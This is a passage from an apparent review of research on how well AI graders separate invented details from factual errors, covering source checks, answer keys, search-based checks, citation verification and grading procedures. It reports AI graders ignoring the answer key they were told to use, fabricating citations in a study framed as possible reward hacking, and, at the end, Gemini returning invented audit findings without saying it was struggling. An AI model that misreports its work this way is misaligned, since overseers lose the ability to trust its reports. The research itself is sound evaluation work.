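| o3, general | Unverifiable | 63% | 77% | 69 |
| o3, financial | Numerical | 37% | 87% | 52 |
| o3, financial | Temporal | 90% | 79% | 84 |
| o3, financial | Unverifiable | 94% | 68% | 79 |

On general text, GPT-4.1 mini's recall was almost three times as high for entity errors as for unverifiable statements. But it used the "entity" label wrongly so often that the two F1 scores are nearly equal. For o3, the differences between entity errors and the two kinds of unsupported statement are small.

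On financial text, o3's F1 was much higher for unverifiable statements than for wrong numbers, although it caught more of the wrong numbers. But it did better on wrong dates and periods than on unverifiable statements, so the result doesn't show that fabrications are generally easier to detect than factual errors.

A grader's precision also falls when it flags a real error but gives it the wrong label, so low precision doesn't necessarily mean that it flagged sound text. In the simpler test, which ignored error types, GPT-4.1 mini had 100% recall and 70% precision on general text. It may therefore have given a different label to many of the unverifiable statements it was counted as missing, or flagged some other error nearby.

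The prompt may also have affected the results. The printed prompt, for the financial test, includes a reference but opens with a statement that the passage contains factual errors, which encourages false alarms. Its worked example is also faulty, because the sentence marked "unverifiable" in the corrected version doesn't appear in the original passage. A grader could take this as an instruction to invent a sentence.

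The paper includes no such prompt for the general test. Its description of the method suggests that those passages also came with references, but doesn't confirm this for GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The paper also wrongly describes o3 as another name for GPT-4o, which leaves some doubt about which model produced the results.

Tan and colleagues also trained a small model, Phi-4, on errors planted in the same way as those in the tests. On financial text, it reached an F1 of 86 for numerical errors and 95 for unverifiable statements. As with other detectors trained this way, its performance may not carry over to errors that occur naturally.

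The SciHal 2025 competition used the same distinction for scientific claims, which entrants had to label as supported by the cited abstracts, contradicted by them or unverifiable. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, in which three small trained models voted on each label. Its F1, averaged over the labels in proportion to their frequency, was 0.60, compared with 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.43 for GPT-4o without such training.

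They don't report scores for each label, so we can't tell whether contradictions were easier to identify than unverifiable claims. They do say that the untrained models had particularly low precision on the "unverifiable" label, but the answer key was inconsistent. When a claim contained information missing from the source, annotators sometimes called it unverifiable and sometimes a contradiction, even when they gave almost the same reason. The test set was also unusually difficult because it contained only claims on which an expert and an automatic detector had initially disagreed.

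Splitting each claim into smaller parts reduced DeepSeek-R1's score to 0.44. The model would reject a whole claim over one unsupported detail, whereas annotators often accepted a claim if its general meaning was supported. Under the annotators' approach, a grader could lose credit for correctly flagging the fabricated Geddie detail in an otherwise correct answer.

### Additions that are true

In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders can distinguish claims that the source supports from claims that are true. They took accurate summaries of news articles and added a short description of something mentioned in them. In one example, the article mentions Belfast without saying where it is. One version of the summary adds that Belfast is a city in the United Kingdom, and another adds that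 it is a city in America. The article supports neither addition, but the first is true.

The test has 1,336 summaries. About a third add something true, a third add something false, and a third add nothing. Graders saw the article and had to classify each summary. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the three categories, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The best result, 0.50, came when GPT-4o first looked for evidence in the article and then searched a knowledge base for whatever was missing.

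Qi and colleagues identify the main difficulty as detecting details that are true but not in the source, and they attribute it to interference from the graders' own knowledge. For example, a grader may accept a correct statement of where Belfast is even though the article never gives its location. This is a different mistake from rejecting the *Dolphin* because it is unfamiliar.

We can learn little about obscure truths from this test, because many of the true additions are probably well known. The false additions were randomly chosen descriptions of unrelated things, so some must have been absurd. Even so, the older models in the study often failed to distinguish "not in the article" from "not true", and we couldn't detect this failure with a test that counts every unsupported addition as an error.

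### Checking against an answer key

An answer key contains much less information than a source. If the question is when the Forth Bridge opened, the key may contain only "4 March 1890". A grader can use that to reject 1893, but not to check the details about Geddie or the *Dolphin*. A grader told to pass any answer that agrees with the key should pass both of those versions, while one told to flag anything absent from the key should flag both, along with the Prince and the last rivet.

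An answer key can work very well when the question has one short answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Gemini's balanced accuracy on such questions was 0.92 when it was given the answer key and 0.85 when it was given the source text. Recall was similar, but the false alarm rate was 4% with the key and 15% with the source text. Part of the key's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the key.

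When Gemini graded news summaries, giving it a reference summary did more harm than good. With only a correct summary written by a person, it scored 0.55, about the same as with no reference. Adding that summary to the article lowered its score from 0.77 to 0.62 and raised false alarms from 31% to 70%. Two good summaries can include different details, so a grader that relies on one will reject correct sentences in the other. This result comes from one grader and one dataset, though it held in three runs.

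A blind grader may also judge an answer against one it recalls itself. On the short-answer questions, Gemini's false-alarm rate fell from 54% to 20% when it saw the answer without the question. The paper suggests that seeing the question led Gemini to recall its own answer and reject anything different. The prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation isn't certain.

Graders can rely on their own answer instead of the key they were given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones and told graders to judge only by the key. When the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, they changed the key to another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or to an unrelated person. Each grader then assessed one answer that matched the new key and one that gave the original answer. A grader that followed instructions would pass the first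 and fail the second.

The results below are for science questions, which produced the largest drops. Half of the answers matched the key, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

| Grader | Accuracy before and after a random replacement | Before and after a plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% → 36% | 92% → 79% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 50% | 99% → 77% |
| Qwen3 30B | 99% → 49% | 92% → 73% |
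| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99% → 85% | 99% → 96% |
| GPT-5 | 98% → 95% | 99% → 98% |

The graders' most common mistake was rejecting an answer that matched the new key. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was a wrong answer that the grader already treated as correct, so the graders could follow the procedure. The problem was worse when the replacement was a famous person. Detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve it.

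Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of AI graders and stress that larger models don't avoid it. But their results are more encouraging for models trained to reason. GPT-5 lost at most three points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better than the ordinary one.

The weakness still matters for developers who use older or cheaper graders, because a grader with outdated knowledge may fail a correct answer even when the answer key is up to date.

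## Can a grader that searches settle whether a claim was invented?

A grader that can search can look a claim up instead of relying on a supplied source or on its own knowledge, which may be outdated. Web search generally helped the graders in HaluCheck. But a search for an invented detail usually finds nothing, and the grader then has to decide whether that means the detail was invented.

In a typical search-based check, a model first splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. In the invented-worker version of the Forth Bridge answer, the claims are that the Prince of Wales opened the bridge, that the opening took place on 4 March 1890, that the Prince secured the last rivet, that the rivet was gilded, and that a riveter named Alexander Geddie lent the Prince a pair of gloves. The grader then writes search queries for each claim, reads the results, and marks the claim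 as supported, contradicted or not found. Some graders search again with a rewritten query if the first results are inconclusive.

A search would find evidence against the year 1893 and nothing about Geddie, the invented riveter. It would find support for the *Dolphin*, a real launch, only if it turned up the local account of the boat trip. If it missed that account, the grader could give the *Dolphin* and Geddie the same verdict.

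### Counting "not found" as wrong

Early scoring methods treated missing evidence in the same way as contrary evidence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split model-written biographies into short claims, compared each claim with Wikipedia and defined

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

A claim lowers this score equally whether Wikipedia contradicts it or omits it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had labelled "not supported". For 13 of them, a specific sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For another 7, the annotators had to read the whole page, often to check for something it should have mentioned if it were true. One of these claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, and his page said nothing about donations. A short biography could easily leave out charitable giving, so this omission is weak evidence against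 the claim, though it would be good evidence against a leading film role. In 3 more cases the annotators were wrong, typically because the fact wasn't on the person's own page.

In 2024, a method called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaced Wikipedia with Google as the source for checking claims. It searches five times for each claim and then decides whether the results support it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues point out in *HALLUHARD* (2026) that SAFE uses only the short extracts on the results page, so it can reject a true claim when the supporting passage is further down a document.

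In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. About 94% of the claims in that category were therefore inconclusive. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as a claim that a journal had published an unnamed review about nicotine in 2019.

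*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this method, with GPT-5 as the grader. *LLMpedia* (2026) instead keeps a separate "insufficient" verdict, and its prompt allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. The paper warns that without this rule, a grader may treat missing evidence as a contradiction and so overcount false claims.

The two approaches give different results for the Forth Bridge answers:

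| Version | Share of claims supported | Claims refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Wrong year | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| Invented worker | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| *Dolphin*, if the search finds the local account | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| *Dolphin*, if the search misses it | 4 of 5 | 0 |

Scoring by the share of supported claims penalises the claim about Geddie, but it penalises the claim about the *Dolphin* just as much when the search misses the account. Counting only refuted claims avoids penalising the *Dolphin* claim, but it also lets a model invent any number of uncheckable details without lowering its score.

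### When an empty search is evidence

How much an empty search reveals depends on how often the search would have succeeded if the claim were true.

Suppose that a search finds support for a share *s* of true details of some kind and never finds apparent support for an invented one. A grader that flags everything it can't find will catch every fabrication and raise false alarms on a share 1 − *s* of the true details, so

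balanced accuracy = (1 + *s*) ÷ 2

If *s* is 0, the grader does no better than a blind grader facing unfamiliar details, and it scores 0.5. If *s* is 0.95, it scores 0.975.

The formula also shows why Geddie is a hard case. Suppose that one in ten details is invented. If searches find 95% of the true ones, as they might for published books, an empty search raises the probability that a detail is invented from 10% to 69%. If searches find only 20% of the true ones, as they might for details like who lent whom a pair of gloves in 1890, the probability rises only to 12%.

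A "not found" verdict can also be the grader's mistake. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the answer key marked as supported or refuted. In 33 of those cases, the system had collected all the evidence it needed.

Graders also make the opposite mistake of reaching a verdict without enough evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the relevant evidence for 300 claims and supplied only passages collected for other claims. One small grader still reached a definite verdict on 43 of them. Of these verdicts, 27 matched the answer key, so the grader may have relied on its memory or on passages that happened to be relevant.

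### Separating a missing source from an unhelpful one

A citation gives the grader something definite to look for. Fan and colleagues built their benchmark around this idea, instructing the answering model to cite sources for its factual claims. The benchmark contains 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming.

Outside programming, the grader extracts each claim together with its citation. It runs up to five rounds of searches, stopping early if it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it opens web pages and PDFs, from which it selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. It then judges whether the reference exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails.

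In one example, a model cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and writes that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The claim fails because, according to the paper, the answers must not change over time. A grader that checked only whether the paper existed would have missed the error.

The prompt for legal questions also distinguishes a missing source from an inaccessible one. If the grader can't find the cited case or law, the reference fails. If a website blocks access or returns an error, the grader answers "N/A" and doesn't record a hallucination. The distinction is sensible, but the listed errors include 404, the standard response when a page doesn't exist. An invented web address would also return a 404, so some fabricated references could go undetected.

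The grader also misses details without a citation, because it extracts only claims that have one. It would miss Geddie unless the answer named a source for the story. For programming questions, Fan and colleagues gave up checking claim by claim, because an answer may define its own function, and a search for that function would find nothing even though the code is fine.

They compared the grader with two people on more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The grader agreed with them on 97% of references and 88% of the checks on content, compared with 94% and 82% for SAFE. These figures combine misses with false alarms, so they don't measure how well the grader separates invented references from obscure real ones. At least one of its errors on legal questions was a false alarm. The grader found a real court opinion online but rejected the reference because it couldn't confirm the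 volume and page numbers in the citation.

The benchmark's results also suggest that the second check, on content, is becoming more important. On research questions, GPT-5.2 gave a faulty reference for 28% of its claims without web search and 6% with it, while 74% and 52% of its claims failed the content check. A claim with a faulty reference automatically fails the content check, so the difference between the two rates is the share of claims whose reference was real but didn't fully support them. That share was about 46% without search and 45% with it. Search made GPT-5.2 cite far fewer works that don't exist, but it barely changed this share. For Claude Opus 4.5, search cut the share from about 45% to 23%. Not all of these claims were fabrications, because the grader also fails a claim that its source supports only in part.

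### Does the cited work exist?

Even invented citations are difficult to check automatically, though they should be the easiest fabrications to settle because a work either exists or doesn't. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a pre-registered study of whether training encourages fabrication, demonstrates the difficulty. Its first stage looked up each citation in databases of academic papers and US court opinions. On a pilot sample of 50 citations that a person had labelled without seeing the results, the lookup agreed with the labels only 46% of the time, because a failed lookup could mean either that the work didn't exist or that the databases lacked it.

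A grader with web search then re-examined the citations that the lookup had labeled fabricated or unverifiable, 31,980 of them in the main study. If the grader labeled a citation real or fabricated, that label replaced the first one. Otherwise the first label stood, so a citation could still count as fabricated after an inconclusive search.

With this second stage, agreement on the pilot sample rose to 96%, although calling every citation real would have scored 88%. The later test had 73 fabricated citations and 77 others, and recall and precision were both 0.78. The system must therefore have flagged about 16 of the 77 others, for a false-alarm rate of 21% and a balanced accuracy of about 0.79.

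The grader was most reliable when it overruled the lookup and called a citation real, which it got right in 43 of the 45 sampled cases. When it called a citation fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60. Labels were less reliable for citations that the lookup had accepted, because the grader didn't check these at first. Only 12 of the 20 in the sample were correctly labelled, and the study later sent 6,852 such citations to the grader. One person supplied all the human labels, so we don't know how often a second expert would have disagreed.

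The study also counts a citation as real if the work exists but the year or journal is wrong, and records the error as a mistake in the details. It counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. Fan and colleagues' grader is much stricter. It failed a citation to a real article for giving the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. The two studies would therefore report different fabrication rates for the same citations.

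Even with fixed rules, the grader's behaviour changed during the study. It called 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations had barely changed. It also skipped the search in 13% of cases, up from 2%. Later it searched as often as it had at first, but it still called 50% of citations fabricated. The cause is unknown. Developers who rely on a search-based grader would need to retest it regularly, since websites and search tools can change even if the model doesn't.

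### Invented cases and wrong page numbers

*Who Checks the Citations?* compares fabricated citations with several kinds of factual error in legal briefs. The researchers planted five types of error in excerpts from real briefs, and also used some misstated rulings that language models had produced by themselves. The graders could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. This table shows the share of each type that three of them caught:

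| Error | What changed | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | The reference leads to no real case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong case name | The name and the reference belong to different real cases | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of page 514, for example | 53% | 19% | 51% |
| Misquotation | One or two words in a quotation | 95% | 79% | 64% |
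| Misrepresented ruling | The case doesn't support the statement | 83% | 60% | 49% |

Graders caught every non-existent case but at most about half of the wrong page numbers. They missed the rest mostly because they lacked access to evidence. Page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases, and a fifth of the opinions that the graders retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A grader can't correct even a simple factual error like a wrong page number without an edition that shows the pages.

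All three graders also raised many false alarms. Precision across all error types was 41% for GPT-5, 29% for Qwen and 17% for Gemini. For Gemini, search tools raised recall from 44% to 67% but lowered precision from 25% to 17%. The graders didn't label suspected errors by type, so we can't calculate precision for each type.

For non-existent cases, however, the benchmark has a useful control. It includes 132 correct citations that CourtListener can't find, and these are much like the *Dolphin*. Combining the two sets gives a rough balanced accuracy:

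| Grader | Non-existent cases caught | Real but missing citations flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 11% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 25% | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84% | 41% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 100% | 62% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 66% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 46% | 0.56 |

GPT-5 and Gemini had the same recall, but Gemini flagged most of the real citations that the database lacked. GPT-5 looked elsewhere and confirmed 40 of the 132, for example by finding another court document that cited the same case. It left 33 undecided. Claude ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, instead of the researchers' system. It often searched for the opinion's content, which avoided false alarms but confirmed only that the case existed, not that the reference number was right.

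These scores probably overstate how well graders would do on real fabrications. The planted cases cite made-up court reporters, which can reveal that they are fake, and the real citations weren't chosen to resemble the planted ones. Still, the best two graders did far better than chance.

Searching longer doesn't always help. GPT-5 repeated a citation lookup in 40% of excerpts, mainly when it had reached a dead end. It was limited to 30 steps per excerpt, and 37% of the analysed misses occurred because it ran out of steps before checking the citation.

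### When a record has gaps

The weaker graders of legal briefs treated a gap in a database as proof that a citation was fake. A gap can also make a grader accept an error it would otherwise have caught. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* shows this with answers that cite outdated internet standards.

The graders saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old standard and its replacement, and could usually work out from these that the old one was no longer current. When they also saw a line from a correct record of replacements, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A catch counted only if the grader gave the replacement as its reason. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". As controls, 48 decoy answers cited older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

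Each cell shows how many of those 24 outdated citations the grader caught, followed by how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged:

| Grader | Texts alone | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 23 / 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 1 |

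Adding the record made every grader worse at catching the affected citations. Gemini's balanced accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.52, even though it still had both texts. With the warning, Gemini recovered to 0.90, and GPT-5.5 and Claude also returned to about their earlier levels. Claude had lost so few catches that its recovery could be due to chance. Gemma recovered only 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

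The false alarms returned along with the catches, which suggests that the graders switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other. Trusting the record wasn't unreasonable, since nothing in the original version suggested that it had gaps. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made the line true but didn't restore the catches. Gemini caught 6 of the 24 with this wording, and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

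The test covers outdated documents, not fabrications, but a grader might react the same way to a citation checker that reports "no problems found" for an invented source. In most of the missed cases, the graders passed the answer without comment, so a developer would have had no sign of the conflict. When the researchers later let the graders report that the record and the texts disagreed, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations and the other graders for at most 3. Gemini, at least, seems to have often detected a conflict that it left out of its earlier verdicts.

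## Do instructions and grading procedures help?

A grader may find no support for the detail about the riveter Alexander Geddie and still give the Forth Bridge answer a high score, because the date and the Prince are right. Better instructions could correct that, but they can't give a blind grader knowledge it lacks. They are therefore more likely to change how many details it flags than how well it distinguishes invented details from obscure true ones.

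### Noticing an error without penalising it

An invented detail counts as a minor fault on some scoring scales. With one prompt in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the grader scores factuality from 1 to 5. A "weakly-supported minor claim" that doesn't change the conclusion lowers the score to 4, while major errors that make the answer incorrect lower it to 1. A grader that noticed both errors might therefore give 4 to the Forth Bridge answer with the invented worker and 1 or 2 to the one with the wrong year.

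An overall score can hide even that one point. Suppose a grader gives the invented-worker answer 4 for factuality and 5 each for helpfulness, clarity and completeness. It gives the correct answer 4 for completeness, because it lacks detail, and 5 for everything else. Both answers average 4.75, so someone who sees only the averages can't tell whether the grader missed the fabrication or considered it unimportant.

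Graders can also be more lenient than their instructions allow. In two of the student solutions that *RealMath-Eval* examines, the grader names the student's key mistake but still gives too many marks. The paper finds that graders tend to be lenient when the approach looks plausible or the final answer is correct.

Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, found a similar problem in notes that AI assistants store about past conversations. A note can state a rumour as fact. In one test, a memory system read "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" and stored that Alice had been promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026. Kwon gave two graders each note and its source, and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. Kwon had labelled 20 of the 44 notes as misleading.

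| Grader | Misleading notes missed | Sound notes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 of 20 | 0 of 24 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 24 | 0.73 |

For some of the misleading notes they missed, the graders wrote that the note preserved the "core fact". They had been asked whether the note would mislead, but they checked whether it kept the claim. Haiku did much better on a separate set of 46 cases with unusual wording, catching 24 of 26 misleading notes and raising no false alarms. Kwon suggests that graders catch the problem when the source is obviously marked as rumour and miss it when the note sounds plausible.

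The test mainly covers lost uncertainty rather than invented details, although the note about Alice also contains an invented date. Kwon used only one prompt and was the only person who labelled the notes. A differently worded question might have produced better results.

The final verdict can even contradict the grader's own reasoning. In one example from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a grader correctly concluded that the relevant passage refuted the false claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Ten graders judged the same 293 claims, and the paper found 27 verdicts that contradicted every passage assessment the grader had made with confidence. In 19 of these cases, the assessments pointed to the correct verdict, so a program that derived the verdict from them would have corrected the mistake.

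A grader can also flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason. When *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* counted any complaint about an answer with an outdated clause, Qwen2.5 14B caught 62% of the faults and Gemma caught 76%. When the complaint had to identify the clause and say that it was no longer in force, Qwen's rate fell to 33% and Gemma's to 24%. These lower figures are rough, because the program that assessed the reasons agreed with a person on only 35 of 50 replies.

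Developers can separate detection from penalty by using two graders. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, first ran the detector Lynx on every answer. Lynx flagged many answers that were only incomplete or were refusals, and its precision was between 36% and 57%. GPT-5 then classified each flagged answer as a contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear, and only the first two categories counted as hallucinations. The developer can decide separately how much each category matters. Because the second grader checks only flagged answers, it can remove false alarms but can't catch fabrications that Lynx missed.

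### Stricter instructions

Graders can usually tell what counts as an invented detail. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), all seven graders passed a simple check that included one correct answer with an added false detail and another with a true detail that the reference lacked. The paper attributes the differences in the graders' main results to more realistic answers.

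The instruction still has to specify whether an unverifiable claim counts as a fault. Liu and colleagues used separate prompts for this reason. Their contradiction prompt tells the grader to ignore claims that are unsupported or difficult to verify, while the fabrication prompt covers claims that available reliable sources can't substantiate. Geddie counts as a fault only under the second prompt, but a blind grader could also use that prompt to flag the launch *Dolphin*, which is real.

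A much stricter prompt, in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), describes the grader as "extremely strict" and requires it to fail any answer with an unverifiable statement. The grader must also fail answers for factual errors, vague reasoning or missing facts, so a failed answer might contain a fabricated detail or just an imprecise sentence.

Failing an answer for a single doubtful detail also makes false alarms add up. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 20% of obscure true details, each independently. It would fail 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of sound answers with five such details, and 89% of those with ten. A long, well-researched answer is therefore more likely to fail than a short, general one.

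Whether graders respond to changes in the wording of their instructions seems to depend on the grader and the kind of change. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety rubric with a lenient one and found that between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. At least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected. The instructions clearly affected these graders' verdicts, but changing how strict a grader is doesn't by itself make it more accurate.

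Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much weaker response when they reversed a criterion's meaning. Using medical conversations, they kept the answer the same and had another model rewrite the criterion to mean the opposite. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs when Gemma had written the answers and 32.2% when Llama had. In a separate test, they kept the criterion the same and compared an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it. The grader gave the expected pair of verdicts in 37.7% of 493 cases.

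These results come from one small grader, Qwen2.5 7B, and larger models may do better. The rubric test probably also exaggerates the problem, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that doesn't mention dosage fails both a requirement to recommend a low dose and a requirement to recommend a high one. But this can't explain the poor results when the researchers changed the answer, unless many of the new answers didn't satisfy or violate the criterion as intended. A developer who adds "penalise invented details" to a small grader's prompt should therefore test whether the verdicts change.

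A more lenient grader is sometimes better. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), graders saw an earlier episode of checking and repair before assessing step-by-step solutions. In one comparison, three models' detection rates fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, but their false-alarm rates fell by 2.8 to 6.5 points, so balanced accuracy rose slightly for all three. The paper found no detectable improvement in their ability to tell sound solutions from faulty ones. The graders had been too strict before, and about four in five of their original false alarms cited errors they had made up.

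### Examples labelled by people

Examples can show a grader what to count as an error and give it facts about the case. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used examples for both purposes in a method called FaithJudge. Their main test set has 75 articles and ten model-written summaries of each. People marked the hallucinated words in the summaries and noted the relevant parts of the article. To assess each summary, the grader sees the other nine summaries of the same article with their annotations.

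Without examples, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best balanced accuracy on this set, at 68.8%. With FaithJudge, it reached 84.0%. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but the small Llama 3.1 8B did not improve on its best earlier result.

Here is how often o3-mini flagged each kind of summary when it used FaithJudge:

| What people found in the summary | Summaries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted or unsupported information | 396 | 322 (81%) |
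| Information supported by world knowledge but absent from the article | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| An unclear case | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| No hallucination | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The 84.0% balanced accuracy uses only the first and last rows. If the true additions in the second row were counted as the sound items instead, it would be (0.81 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.70. Flagging these additions may be right when a summary has to stick to its source, but the grader also couldn't reliably identify them as true. When given a separate label for harmless additions, it applied that label to only 10 of the 84.

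Tamber and colleagues also found that with more examples, the grader caught many more hallucinations and raised slightly more false alarms. The examples therefore did more than lower the grader's threshold for flagging.

FaithJudge's main drawback is that it needs labelled summaries of the same article. If another answer about the Forth Bridge had mentioned Geddie, and a person had noted that no source supports the mention, the grader could reuse that finding. The method suits a leaderboard that tests many models on the same articles, but it helps little with a user's new question.

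General examples may only change how strict a grader is. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, found that examples didn't improve every grader's agreement with people. With examples, one grader, Fanar, went from missing 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm to missing about five, but that change alone doesn't show that it became more accurate.

### Demanding a quotation for every claim

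*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that a grader assessing a whole answer at once can miss an isolated hallucination because correct text surrounds it. One remedy is to split the answer into claims and check each against the source. *FaithLens* (2025) found that this improved detection "to a certain extent". In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, however, GPT-4o's average balanced accuracy over four datasets was 73.0% when it checked a list of claims and 76.6% or 77.4% when it assessed whole summaries. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not have caused the drop.

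A stricter version requires the grader to quote the passage that supports each claim, or to mark the support as missing. This makes it harder for the grader to approve Geddie just because the date is correct. A 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, reports a dramatic improvement from this method.

Four graders (gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 3 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) judged 200 outputs that contained confirmed fabrications. Without a source, the graders approved between 43% and 100% of these outputs. With the source, approval ranged from 0% for one grader to 65% for another, although both had the same instructions. Adding line-by-line quotation reduced gpt-oss-120b's approval rate from 11% to 0.5%.

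This evidence is preliminary and comes from one researcher's funding proposal. All the outputs came from a single technology and AI news pipeline, and the researcher had tried the quotation method on only one model. The proposal gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell whether gpt-oss got better at telling errors from correct details or just flagged more of both.

Larger studies that also count correct verdicts that are lost are less encouraging. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* accepts a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the grader has identified at least one passage that clearly supports that verdict, the evidence covers the whole claim, and the grader has reported any conflict. Otherwise, the system changes the verdict to "not enough information".

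The rules changed 114 verdicts across the ten graders. Of these, 57 went from correct to wrong, 22 went from wrong to correct, and 35 were wrong both before and after. The effect ranged from a net gain of four correct verdicts for one grader to a net loss of 15 for another, which often reported that the evidence didn't fully cover a claim it had called supported. The rules therefore tested how carefully a model filled in the form as well as whether it had evidence.

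*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested a more elaborate procedure on 300 claims with supplied evidence. Two models propose findings with quotations, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the source. Another model then judges what each quotation establishes, without being shown what the first two models used it to argue. The program derives the verdict from the findings that remain, or gives no verdict if none do.

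| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One reading by a small grader | 186 |
| Quotation procedure alone | 153–164 |
| Small grader, overruled when the quotation procedure reaches a verdict | 195 |
| Majority of five readings by the small grader | 196 |

The quotation procedure did worse alone because it gave no verdict on almost half of the claims. When it gave one, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. Using it to overrule the small grader helped, but asking that grader five times helped just as much at a similar cost.

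A program can confirm that a quotation exists, but not that it supports the claim. For example, a careless grader could quote Network Rail's sentence about the size of the workforce to support a claim about a riveter called Geddie, and the quotation would pass the check.

Kwon's study includes a small test closer to fabrication. For each sentence in a stored note, a model had to decide whether the source supported it and quote the source for either verdict, giving the closest text it could find if it called the sentence unsupported. One of the bad notes said Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, when the email had only asked them both whether logistics could build a report. The model caught 8 of 27 notes with invented or wrongly inferred claims and flagged 6 of 65 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.60. This is far below the near-perfect result in the Manifund proposal, although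 the notes contained subtler errors and one person had labelled them.

Quotations are still useful because a person can check a quoted complaint quickly, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as a general solution.

### Checking many documents at once

A developer may want to save time by giving a grader several documents at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three changes in each of 150 academic papers: a spelling mistake, a reversed claim such as "fragile" for "robust", and an absurd phrase. They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the changes in 60 of these papers.

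| Test | Papers | Planted changes found |
|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Batches of three and seven | 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Six batches of eight | 48 | 4 of 144 |

In the largest test, Gemini returned a neat table of findings, with page numbers and supposed original wording, without reporting that it was having trouble. Many of the findings were made up. For example, it reported a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", but neither phrase appeared in any of the papers. Gemini had apparently inferred what kind of error the researchers were looking for and fabricated more examples.

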